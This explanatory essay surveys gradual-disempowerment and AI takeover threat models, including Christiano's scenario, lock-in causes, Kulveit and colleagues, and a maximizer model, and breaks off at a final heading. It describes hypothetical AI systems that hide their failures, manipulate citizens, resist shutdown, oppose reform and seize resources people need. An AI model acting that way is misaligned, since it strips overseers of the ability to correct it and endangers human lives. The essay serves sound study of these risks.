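# Whether Humans Would Survive a Gradual Loss of Control to AI, and Which Paths Lead to Extinction

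## Gradual failure, extinction, and what it means for survival to be stable

A gradual failure is a loss of human control that happens over years as AI systems take over economic and political functions, with no single moment of defeat. Companies let software decide prices, hiring and investment because it earns them more than their managers did. Governments hand over policing and the drafting of laws, and later the command of armed forces. Each transfer may be reasonable on its own, but together they can leave humans disempowered, which means alive and perhaps rich, but unable to change the direction of their society. Whether they would go on living, and for how long, remains open.

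In the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, a single very capable system suddenly overwhelms humanity. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. On this view, the erosion takes years, but the collapse may be quick.

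Delegating decisions to AI systems is already common. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki observed that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and the distribution of authority. In their view, the danger begins when people permanently lose that ability, regardless of how much work the machines are doing by then.

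### Christiano's two-part scenario

Much of the discussion goes back to *What failure looks like*, a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano described failure in two parts, and thought the familiar image of a malicious system taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong. Both parts assume that developers have failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, and that AI spreads broadly through society before anything goes badly wrong. If progress came fast enough, Christiano expected failure to look more like the familiar image.

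Part I describes a failure that Christiano called "going out with a whimper", in which measurable goals displace human intentions. Machine learning works by trying an enormous number of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it favours goals that people can measure over short periods. For most of what people care about, they have only a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In one of Christiano's examples, automated policing would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, at first by preventing crime, but eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. For a while people would notice such problems and fix the proxies. As society grew more complex, that work would also be left to automated trial and error, and in the end the systems would oppose attempts at reform. There might be no point at which everyone agreed that things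 had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

Part II adds influence-seeking systems, which tend to increase their own power and resources whatever task their makers gave them. Such a system can do well in training because good performance helps it gain influence, and at first it makes itself useful. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when a law enforcement system whose bad behaviour has been discovered starts seizing resources and resisting being switched off. The decisive change comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack knocks out a few systems, their failure creates conditions that other systems never encountered in training,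 and the failures spread. Similar cascades happen without AI, but Christiano thought the aftermath would be different here because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain and people probably could not get rid of them.

Part I as written does not end in extinction. Humanity spreads through the stars, but present-day human values are only one fairly weak force among many. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) concludes that Part I is an existential catastrophe in its own right only if it ends in lock-in, a state that those living in it can no longer reverse. Part II describes "lots of obvious destruction" and a total loss of control, but it doesn't say that everyone dies either.

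Christiano was more explicit in the comments under the post, where he wrote that if the only problem is that people have specified the wrong goals, developers could probably still build systems that avoid killing anyone. For instance, they might train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos that human raters find acceptable. The videos would still look fine after society had gone wrong, because the problems would be too complicated for the raters to follow. But he also conceded that Part I is misleading about timing. The period in which humans have lost control and the machines still behave could last perhaps only about a year before a robot takeover. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that such in-between conditions are unstable and tend to resolve into one extreme or the other. Readers often cite Part I as the mild, survivable version of AI catastrophe, but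 by Christiano's own account it mostly describes the last period in which anyone could have changed the result.

Clarke also asked how bad the locked-in world of Part I would be, and listed four possibilities:

- Humans become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, much as insect species do today.
- Humans survive, free of disease and ageing, but without real freedom or understanding, and pass their lives in virtual realities that are addictive and unrewarding.
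- The world is better than today's. Humans keep some influence, though their values are one force among several and they get the use of perhaps 1% of the resources of the reachable universe.
- The world is much better than today's, because people corrected the proxies along the way and the proxies came to capture much of what people value. Even then, humanity does not use all the resources it could have had.

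Clarke thought Christiano had the third possibility in mind and could not see why it would be the most likely. Humans go extinct only in the first, and nobody there sets out to cause it, just as a farmer who drains a marsh doesn't do it to kill the beetles. The first two possibilities are hard to tell apart by looking at who controls what, because humans have almost no power in either. They differ in whether something keeps maintaining the conditions that human bodies need.

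### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction means the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. Nor is a population extinct when it can no longer reproduce, though it may be on the way there, or when its estimated chance of survival is low. They also point out that people live scattered across the globe, that some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, and that some would adapt. An argument that AI could cause extinction by wrecking the world's institutions therefore also has to explain what would kill the people who can live without them.

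In an unrecoverable collapse, some humans survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a civilization. Permanence is difficult to establish because survivors who have not recovered after three centuries may recover in the fourth. Their civilization would not need to resemble the present world to count as a recovery.

Disempowerment leaves humans alive, and possibly numerous and comfortable, but unable to change their society's direction. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of the present course of AI development. It argues that AI systems that care even slightly about human welfare would leave people a small share of resources, enough to live well on. In a harsher form, absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs within a rich economy. This form is much closer to extinction, so a theory that predicts "disempowerment"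 without specifying which kind omits the distinction that matters for survival.

Captivity is a narrower case in which AI systems deliberately keep humans alive and decide where they live, how many there are and whether they have children. The systems might do this because they find humans useful, are curious about them or retain some concern for them. Captive humans' safety depends on that motive lasting, unlike the safety of people whom the machines merely leave alone.

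Lasting suffering means that humans survive, but in conditions so bad that they would be better off dead, and with no way out. Farm animals show that survival and suffering can go together. Humans keep very large numbers of hens alive for their eggs, and the hens benefit little. So even if humans were guaranteed to survive, their lives could still be very bad.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world where civilization survives in a terrible form, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. The last category includes lasting suffering and the worse kinds of captivity and disempowerment. Because "existential catastrophe" covers all of these outcomes, a high estimate of existential risk may include only a small risk of extinction. A disempowered population can also die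 out later, and the case for extinction by gradual failure consists mostly of reasons to expect this.

### Stability in words and as a formula

Survival is stable if a threat to human life sets off a response that reduces the threat, and unstable if the threat makes itself worse. Take a food shortage. In a society that humans control, prices rise, newspapers report hunger, voters grow angry, and a government that wants to stay in office buys grain. Each step helps reduce the shortage. Now suppose a shortage of the same size hits people who own nothing, whose work nobody needs, and whose votes change nothing. Hunger then weakens them and leaves them even less able to claim a share of the next harvest.

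The idea has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of survival. Let the hazard, written δ, be the chance of extinction in a given year, provided that it has not happened before. In a short stretch of time dt, humanity loses a fraction δ·dt of whatever chance of survival it still had. If S(t) is the chance of being alive at time t, then dS/dt = −δS, with S(0) = 1, and the solution is

S(T) = exp(−H(T)), where H(T) is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard from now until T.

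*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula to human-caused existential catastrophes in general, and it works equally well for extinction alone. The paper uses it to show that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. Roughly, this means the world has to keep getting safer.

Suppose the hazard stays constant at 0.1% a year. Over 1,000 years it adds up to 1, so the chance of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%. Over 10,000 years it adds up to 10, and the chance falls below one in 22,000, approaching zero as the period grows. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year but declines smoothly, halving every century. The total over all future time is then 0.1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.144, and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%. Half of that total falls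 in the first century. (If the hazard instead halved in a single step at the end of each century, the total would be 0.2 and the chance 82%.)

A declining hazard is not enough to make survival stable, as two further cases show. In the first, the hazard falls ever more slowly, to half its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200 and a quarter after 300. In the second, it falls quickly at first but levels off at 0.001% a year.

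| Hazard, starting from 0.1% a year | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 100,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, century by century | 79% | 50% | 0 |
| Falls quickly towards a floor of 0.001% | 86% | 32% | 0 |

After 1,000 years the last three rows look much alike, so an observer living then could hardly tell which of the three described their world. Only the second row is stable survival in the full sense, where the total risk over all future time stays well below certainty. "For ever" needs qualifying because asteroids and supervolcanoes would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set these natural dangers aside, citing an estimate that the risk from them is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

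A world in which nothing changes is therefore not safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if technological development stopped today, the hazard would stay at its present level permanently, and catastrophe would eventually happen. The same is true of a disempowered humanity. If AI systems leave people in peace but a small yearly chance of extinction persists, and nobody is working to reduce it, humanity will eventually go extinct, though probably not for a long time.

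The hazard also rises if a society handles every existing danger slightly worse, even if its AI systems never harm anyone on purpose. Clarke notes that Part I might raise other risks while being harmless in itself, and gives the example of an algorithm that offers health advice during a pandemic. It recommends a complete lockdown because its goal is to minimise excess deaths in the short term, but more people die in the long run from effects on mental health and the economy that are harder to measure.

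There are good reasons not to treat a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction as a forecast. The figure comes from the *Stern Review*, a study of the economics of climate change, which used it to discount the future. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that a fixed rate makes sense only for someone who is sure of the rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's number at least ten times too high. If the two views get equal weight, with Ng's rate set at 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. Averaging the two rates before calculating survival would give 0.4%, which is far too low. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore raises the estimated chance of survival, but either rate, if it never changed, would still bring the chance of surviving forever to zero.

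The essay's other objection bears more directly on gradual failure. Some dangers last as long as the conditions that produce them, as with nuclear war in a world that has nuclear weapons, while others end once a transition is over. The arrival of superintelligent AI might be a transitional danger, and a benign superintelligence might even suppress the other dangers. Gradual failure is hard to classify because the handover of power is a transition, but it leaves humans in lasting dependence on decisions they cannot influence. The danger should fall after the handover if the machines' treatment of humans settles into a fixed and tolerable pattern, but there is no particular reason to expect a fall if competition between machines, or their continued growth, keeps changing that treatment.

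Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect the hazard to fall in general. In their model, better technology allows more consumption but also creates more danger, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption drops steeply enough, the hazard rises, peaks and then falls fast enough for the total hazard over time to be finite. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

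The mechanism works only if the planner wants the people in the model to live. A government answerable to its citizens at least approximates such a planner. After a gradual failure, systems that pursue profit, reported security or their own influence would choose between output and human safety, and growing wealth would not lead them to spend more on keeping humans alive for that reason. Growth could then keep adding dangers without the spending needed to offset them. One therefore cannot assume that the optimistic result for a world governed by humans would still hold, although the hazard would not necessarily rise, since AI systems might value human life for other reasons.

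### Four routes to extinction

Four routes could keep the hazard from falling, or drive it up until no one is left.

- Maximizers, systems that push some quantity as high as it can go, could remake the world into whatever state scores best on their goal, and, as Donald Hobson argued in a comment under Clarke's post, for most goals that state would contain no humans.
- Systems selected for gaining influence could take the resources that people need to live, or kill people who stand in their way.
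- An economy that no longer needs human labour could stop supplying humans with food, shelter and energy, without any system intending their deaths.
- Very fast industrial growth run by machines could ruin the conditions for life on Earth, which, according to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, would cause extinction if AI systems held full power and had no motive to keep humans alive, even though keeping them alive would cost very little.

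## Whether a world of partial human control can last

Each of these routes takes time, so much depends on how long humans could stay alive with some power but not enough to decide where society goes. If that condition lasts, people have years or generations to repair it. If it tends to shift towards full human control or none, the direction of the shift matters more than anything people do later.

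### Why control might go to one extreme

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argues that partial human control would not last. If people had fairly aligned AI systems, they would immediately use them to make the next systems better aligned and to undo earlier damage, such as the harm from social media feeds that maximise clicks. Each improvement would make the next one easier. But if people had already lost the power to reverse things, nothing would protect their remaining influence, and they would lose nearly all control over the future.

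Shulman is describing an unstable balance, like a pencil standing on its point. In an invented example, human control is measured from 0 to 100, the balance point is 50, and any distance from that point doubles every year. A society that starts at 49 reaches zero in a little under six years, and one that starts at 49.9 takes about nine. Starting ten times closer to the balance point gains only about three years, so a long stay in the middle would need either a remarkable coincidence or some force that pushes control back toward that point.

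Both halves of the argument have weak points. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, partly agreed with Shulman's hopeful half, in that he expected AI to improve human reasoning as it grew more capable. But the commenter SoerenMind pointed out that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to solve alignment. People could then rely only on solutions they could check, and if checking were easy enough for that, supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. The pessimistic half treats "the power to reverse things" as a single power, which it probably isn't. A country might be unable to remove AI from its banks but still able to ban it from its courts.

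Shulman's argument is also about control, and people can survive without it. If the argument is right, humans who fall below the balance point can no longer respond to threats against them, and their survival depends on what the AI systems happen to do.

Shulman allowed one exception. Several centres of power, each made up of humans and AI systems, might be closely matched, and AI might take over some of them before the others had solved alignment. In Shulman's example, AI systems seize the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control, and both kinds of state survive. Humans then control part of the world, although each state is entirely under either human or AI control. This is much better for the survival of the species than losing control everywhere, since one safe country is enough. However, it lasts only as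 long as the human-run states can defend themselves, and they would still be exposed to anything the AI-run states did to the atmosphere.

Christiano's estimate of about a year for the middle period rested on the expectation that dangerous AI would arrive shortly before an enormous acceleration in technology. If machines have surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, Christiano wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. Christiano also expected that, in the likeliest failures, AI would avoid openly killing people for "a long subjective time". Both can be true if AI systems work so fast that as much happens in one calendar year as now happens in decades. The people in courts and parliaments would still have only that one year to act.

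### Five causes of lock-in

Clarke asked what would stop people from fixing a slower failure, in which many of them can see that something is wrong. One obstacle is a collective action problem. A police chief who suspects that a predictive algorithm treats some groups unfairly can switch it off, but the department will then need more officers for the same work, its reported crime figures will probably get worse, and the chief's career will suffer. Firms with competitors and politicians facing elections are in a similar position, so all of them may keep using systems they would prefer nobody used.

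A common rule would solve this, but regulatory capture makes such rules hard to pass, because people who profit from the systems spend money to prevent them. Clarke mentions that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to bring in new rules in 2019. The evidence of harm is also ambiguous, which weakens the case for a rule. AI systems that pursue measurable goals do well on those measures, so their defenders can point to rising incomes and falling crime, while critics may have little more than a sense that life is getting worse. Misinformation can add to the confusion even if nobody believes it, by distracting people who are trying to work out what has gone wrong.

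Competition, lobbying and doubt delay a repair, and dependency could make the delay permanent. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would attack the research, but hardly anyone would give up electric power, since doing so would destabilise society and perhaps bring it down. AI adds the problem of deskilling. Once machines do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, societies will save money by closing most of the schools that train humans for those jobs, and after a generation few people will be able to take the work back.

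Finally, the AI systems may oppose the repair, because switching off a system that keeps reported crime low would raise it. How far they would go depends on how general they are. A narrow police system that minimises complaints by the end of each day would not run a campaign to change public opinion, though it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide the public over other issues, cut the funding for rival kinds of AI, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Shah, commenting on Clarke's list, thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

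Some critics object that nothing on the list would make a loss of control permanent unless the AI systems seek power. Competition and doubt already slow people down, but there is no obvious reason for them to get much worse over several centuries, and people would have all that time to pass laws. If AI companies capture their regulators, the problem is the bad aims of the companies' human owners. Dependence does no lasting harm as long as people can find and fix the faults in what they depend on. YouTube, for instance, first designed its recommendation system to maximise clicks, and later changed it to learn from human feedback without having to abolish it. On this view, only resistance from the AI systems could make repair permanently impossible, and a system that resists repair is already seeking power.

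The objection is largely right about what would make a failure permanent, but it assumes that people will keep the ability to find and fix faults, which deskilling destroys. Clarke's own example of dependency is farming, which arguably made human health worse for thousands of years. Farmers outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations they had too many people to feed, and too little skill at hunting, to go back. So people can become unable to give up a technology even if it does not seek power.

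Humanity could also go extinct before people regain control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a period of partial control carried a 1% chance of extinction each year and that people needed a century to end it. Humanity's chance of surviving that century would be about 37%, even though the loss of control never became irreversible.

### How losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

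People could also gradually lose control without any AI system seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today mostly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need humans as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas need people to spread them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out.

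This dependence limits how badly a society can treat its members. Kulveit and colleagues note that even terrible regimes have all relied on humans, and that such systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. If AI can do the work, generate the tax revenue, staff the police and spread ideas, a society could keep running smoothly while its people died. This is the paper's most relevant point about survival, because societies' need for people has always been a reason to expect that people would survive.

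Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human control in one area to worsen the losses in others. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and earns more. It spends some of the money on lobbying and advertising to win rules and public attitudes that favour further replacement, and then earns more again. The tobacco industry worked to influence governments and public opinion in much the same way for decades.

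Attempts to restore human control can also fail or backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the payments make up for lost wages, but the government then depends on the companies for money and the citizens depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, whose rulers have less reason to listen to their citizens because they depend on them less. Citizens who wanted to protest would be protesting against the government that pays their income. Similarly, a government with the power to block harmful AI-made propaganda also has more power over what its citizens can read. Conversely, giving voters more say over the state could give AI-made culture more influence over it, since that culture may by then be shaping what voters want.

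People could grow richer during much of a gradual loss of control to AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They think this could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which basic goods run short, and plausibly to extinction.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated a related process, in which AI systems direct governments' attention and money towards visible crises and away from slow, structural dangers. Without safeguards, the human capacity to govern fell to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, this took 25 to 35 years. These numbers deserve little weight, because Sahoo assumes that institutions below a certain capacity cannot realistically recover. They do illustrate how a safeguard might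 delay this loss by a decade or so without preventing it.

### Whether people would correct the course

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, the public mostly looks on as it loses its place in society, which Jedlička finds hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

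Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and already regulate AI in different ways. People might even act before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a break in social life that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and is large enough to redirect or halt the technology.

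This criticism casts more doubt on how smoothly the gradual scenarios unfold than on how they end. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect automated surveillance and policing to make it ineffective, and they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A strike hurts employers who need the strikers, so strikes would become less effective as AI replaces workers. Jedlička also grants that a failed revolt may strengthen the order it attacks, and that humans could permanently lose control even if they lived peacefully alongside superior AI. Still, the point about institutions makes a patchwork like Shulman's more likely than a uniform worldwide decline.

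Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, is more optimistic and thinks Christiano's scenario is very unlikely to end in extinction. Barten assumes that no single AI system could take over the world, because one that could would probably have done so before a gradual failure had time to develop. In Barten's view, each system would run only a small part of the world, and companies and governments would introduce them years apart, so harm from one would lead to lawsuits, public anger and new rules before the next arrived.

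Barten adds that the systems would have different owners and aims, and would often work against each other. If an AI chief executive let a factory use so much oxygen that people suffered, an AI journalist would have a reason to report it and an AI policymaker would have a reason to step in. Ordinary regulation of how people use AI, like the European Union's AI Act, would deal with most dangers as they appeared. Even if many systems failed at once, there would still be people in the Amazon and on remote islands who have little contact with the outside world and need nothing from it.

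Most of the replies to Barten concern timing. Public anger about oxygen matters while humans control the press and the government. Later, AI systems would settle the question by bargaining with one another, and human complaints would count only if some of those systems cared about them. Rivalry does not protect bystanders either. Humans have brought chimpanzees close to extinction without a master plan, while competing with each other. AI systems with different goals might also cooperate when it benefited them, as humans do. Barten conceded that the scenario seemed to involve more capable AI, in more powerful positions, than the original argument had assumed. Barten still considered extinction unlikely, but was less confident about how low the risk was.

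In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a related reason for hope. The most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai replied that they might prefer a catastrophe if they expected humans to take their influence back otherwise. If Dai is right, a serious human attempt to correct course could set off the disaster, especially if it began after the AI systems had become strong enough to resist.

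Correction therefore has to come early. Fast change is more likely to prompt people to act, but it leaves them less time, and institutions move slowly even when everyone in them is alarmed. Clarke observes that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared more quickly. For AI, Clarke was unsure which effect would be stronger, but leaned towards thinking that faster is worse. Barten's mechanism looks sound if the transition takes decades, but close to useless if it takes Christiano's single year.

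### The colonisation of New Zealand

The British colonisation of New Zealand shows what can happen to people who lose control gradually and do not get it back. Clarke considers it a fairly close analogy to Part I of Christiano's scenario. When James Cook arrived in 1769, the Māori were the only people there. British traders later offered guns and metal tools in exchange for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the intertribal wars that followed. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for the equivalent of about 225,000 New Zealand dollars today.

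It was also hard to tell at first that anything was wrong. Early trade made the Māori better off, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land and fought those who resisted. Collective action, ambiguity and opposition, three of Clarke's five causes, all contributed.

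The change was quick. According to Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, an entry in New Zealand's national online encyclopedia, there was about one settler for every 40 Māori in 1840. By 1860 the two groups were equal in number, and 65% of the land had left Māori ownership. From 1874 the Māori made up less than a tenth of the population, and this remained so for a century. Their numbers fell for most of the 19th century and then recovered:

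| Year | Estimated Māori population |
|---|---|
| 1769 | 100,000 (disputed) |
| 1840 | 70,000 to 90,000 |
| 1858 | 60,000 |
| 1896 | 42,000 |
| 2025 | 932,300 |

The conventional figure for 1769, 100,000 people, is the least certain. Pool and Kukutai attribute it to Cook and consider it the most realistic estimate. But according to an NZ Herald article, it comes from a 1778 book by Johann Forster, the naturalist on Cook's second expedition, Cook never approved it, and none of the usual arguments for it carries serious weight. Estimates for Hawai'i in the article range from 7 to 29 people per square kilometre, whereas 100,000 people in New Zealand would be about 0.4. On the conventional figure, the Māori population fell by 58% between 1769 and 1896, and the fall was larger if the true starting number was higher.

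Introduced diseases such as influenza and measles were the main cause in the first half of the century. Pool and Kukutai estimate that about 4,000 Māori died each year between 1810 and 1840, perhaps 700 of them directly or indirectly because of war. Later, land loss raised child mortality markedly wherever it occurred, and the rate took decades to fall again. Of the Māori girls born in the 1890s, 40% died before their first birthday. Most of these deaths did not depend on anyone wanting the Māori gone, although some settlers were content to see it happen. The scientist Alfred Newman wrote in 1881 that the disappearance of the Māori was hardly a matter for regret.

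Newman was wrong that the Māori would disappear. By the end of the century they had developed some immunity to the new diseases. Māori health practitioners, including Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck, then ran community health programmes that raised life expectancy, and paid work and the welfare provisions of 1938 helped later. Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026) puts the Māori population at 17.5% of the national total in June 2025, and RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025) reports projections that it will probably pass a million in 2033. The modern figure counts everyone who identifies as Māori, including many who also have European ancestors, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 19th-century figures.

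The Māori have lived in a middle condition for about 150 years. They did not regain control of the country, and Clarke describes their values as only one influence on its future, and not an especially strong one. But they survived and kept some influence. This counts against any general rule that partial control must move to one extreme or the other. It is a single case, however, and the decline was steeper on the small islands of the Pacific.

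The Māori recovery is much less reassuring about AI, because it depended on things that humans might lack after a gradual failure. The settlers needed the same air, water and climate as the Māori. The colonial economy used Māori labour, and intermarriage joined many families. A Māori politician, James Carroll, became a cabinet minister, and the welfare state of the 1930s covered Māori as well as settlers. Geography also helped, as Pool and Kukutai report that the Māori remained most numerous in Northland and on the East Coast, where poor soil or bad roads had kept settlers away. Poor soil would not keep machines away, since they might use the land for its minerals, sunlight or space.

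## Systems that maximize a measurable goal without limit

A system that keeps a city supplied with electricity needs only a limited amount of copper and land, but a maximizer, which pursues a measurable goal without limit, can always use more. The systems in a gradual failure begin by doing limited jobs for measurable results. The first route to extinction depends on whether they would turn into maximizers, and on what would then happen to the people around them.

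### From limited jobs to open-ended plans

Clarke's narrow police system, which minimises complaints by the end of each day, could do plenty of harm, but its goal doesn't extend beyond that day. Some researchers expect AI to consist mostly of limited services like this one. In a comment under Clarke's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that there are powerful incentives to build systems that plan far ahead on open-ended problems instead, because such planning gives such a large advantage. A retailer whose software sets each day's prices will tend to lose to a rival whose software plans the whole business over ten years, and political parties and armies face similar competition. Kosoy calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each system benefits whoever deploys it in the short term, but the systems together destroy everything people value in the long term.

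Profit, market share and military strength have no natural stopping point. A system that plans far ahead could still have a limited goal, such as a sales target, and stop when it reaches it. Rohin Shah calls a goal resource-unbounded if a system could score much better on it with many more resources, and he sees danger when such a goal also differs from what people want.

Even a goal with a ceiling may be less safe than it looks. If a system's only goal is to keep a gauge at 100, then once the gauge reads 100 the system can only gain by preventing later disturbances. The AI researcher Michael Cohen argues that more energy and resources can always make a disturbance a little less likely. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked in reply why the system would not settle for good enough, and how it would turn the energy into protection. To use invented numbers, a modest guard might keep the gauge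 safe with a probability of 99.9%, and seizing the world's farmland might raise that to 99.95%. Only a system that maximises the probability would take the farmland. The incentives Kosoy describes explain why firms would pay for planning, but they give firms much less reason to pay for the extra 0.05 percentage points.

Donald Hobson argues that for most goals that do not explicitly favour keeping things as they are, some state of the world scores extremely well and looks nothing like the present. If maximizers do appear, they would push the world towards such states. A law enforcement system might begin with education programmes and cuts in lead pollution, both of which reduce crime, but Hobson sees no sharp line between these measures and using nanotechnology to rewire human brains until everyone obeys the law. A system designed to cure cancer could eliminate the disease by killing the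 people who get it. A weather-predicting system would score best on a planet frozen to absolute zero, where its forecasts would always be right.

People write goals for the world they know, and Hobson thinks those goals stop making sense outside it. If a trading system's measure of success is a broadcast showing a rising graph, then in a world without television the goal amounts to sending a certain pattern of radio waves. Combining many such goals would not produce human values. Hobson concludes that living humans are a very specific arrangement of matter, which would persist only if some system were working to preserve it.

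This argument is about the end state, and Hobson allows that people might survive for decades while things went wrong. The argument assumes that the systems have goals about the state of the whole world and can change it almost without limit. Today's systems meet neither condition, so the argument shows what a maximizer would do with enormous power but doesn't explain how it would get that power.

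### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a less exotic version of this argument mathematically. The model describes the world with L numbers, each measuring something people care about. People's utility, U, rises with each number. Resources are limited, so raising one number uses resources that could have raised another. Each number also has a minimum value. People build a robot whose goal includes only J of the numbers, where J is smaller than L, and the robot pursues that goal forever.

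The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible value, even if the robot has no hostility toward it. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something the goal includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

People might still be better off, if the minimum is tolerable and the gains elsewhere are large. A second theorem gives the conditions under which they are not:

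- For any level of utility, the set of achievable states that are at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the omitted things can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level, provided that the minimum is low enough for that level. The first condition is also necessary. If it fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit without keeping people below that level permanently. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition. It holds if utility and resource use are both simple sums over the separate things, if the benefit of each extra unit of a thing, relative to the resources it uses, keeps falling towards zero, and if the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close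 to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only the first two into the goal because these are easier to measure. With an invented starting point, and with no number allowed below zero, the arithmetic goes as follows:

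| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the goal | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the middle row, the optimisation makes people better off, and the evidence supports anyone who defends it. After that, the score keeps rising while utility falls.

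The loss in this example is a dull website, but the same mechanism kills people if the goal omits food. In another invented example, a community of 100 people has 100 units of land. Each unit of farmland feeds five people, so 20 units feed everyone. Machines on the rest of the land make a product that counts toward the goal. Using x units of land yields 10√x units of output, so each additional unit of land adds less than the one before.

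| Land for machines | Land for food | Measured output | People fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 54.8 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 94.9 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A system told to make 80 units of output would use 64 units of land and leave plenty for farming. A maximizer would take all 100 units of land, even though taking the last 20 raises output by less than 12% and starves everyone. Nobody goes hungry while the machines expand from 30 units of land to 80, so the community could learn very little from a long record of harmless growth about what happens when the machines take the rest.

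The theorem assumes that the goal never changes and that the robot pursues it without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people end up better off if either assumption is relaxed in the right way. The robot could keep everything the goal omits at its present level, although it is hard to make a machine protect many things that nobody has written down. Or people could keep revising the goal so that it always covers what matters most at the moment. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their revisions. People in the early years of Part I do this when they notice bad proxies and fix them. A gradual failure then removes these conditions one at a time, as change speeds up and the systems begin to oppose reform.

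### Putting living humans into the goal

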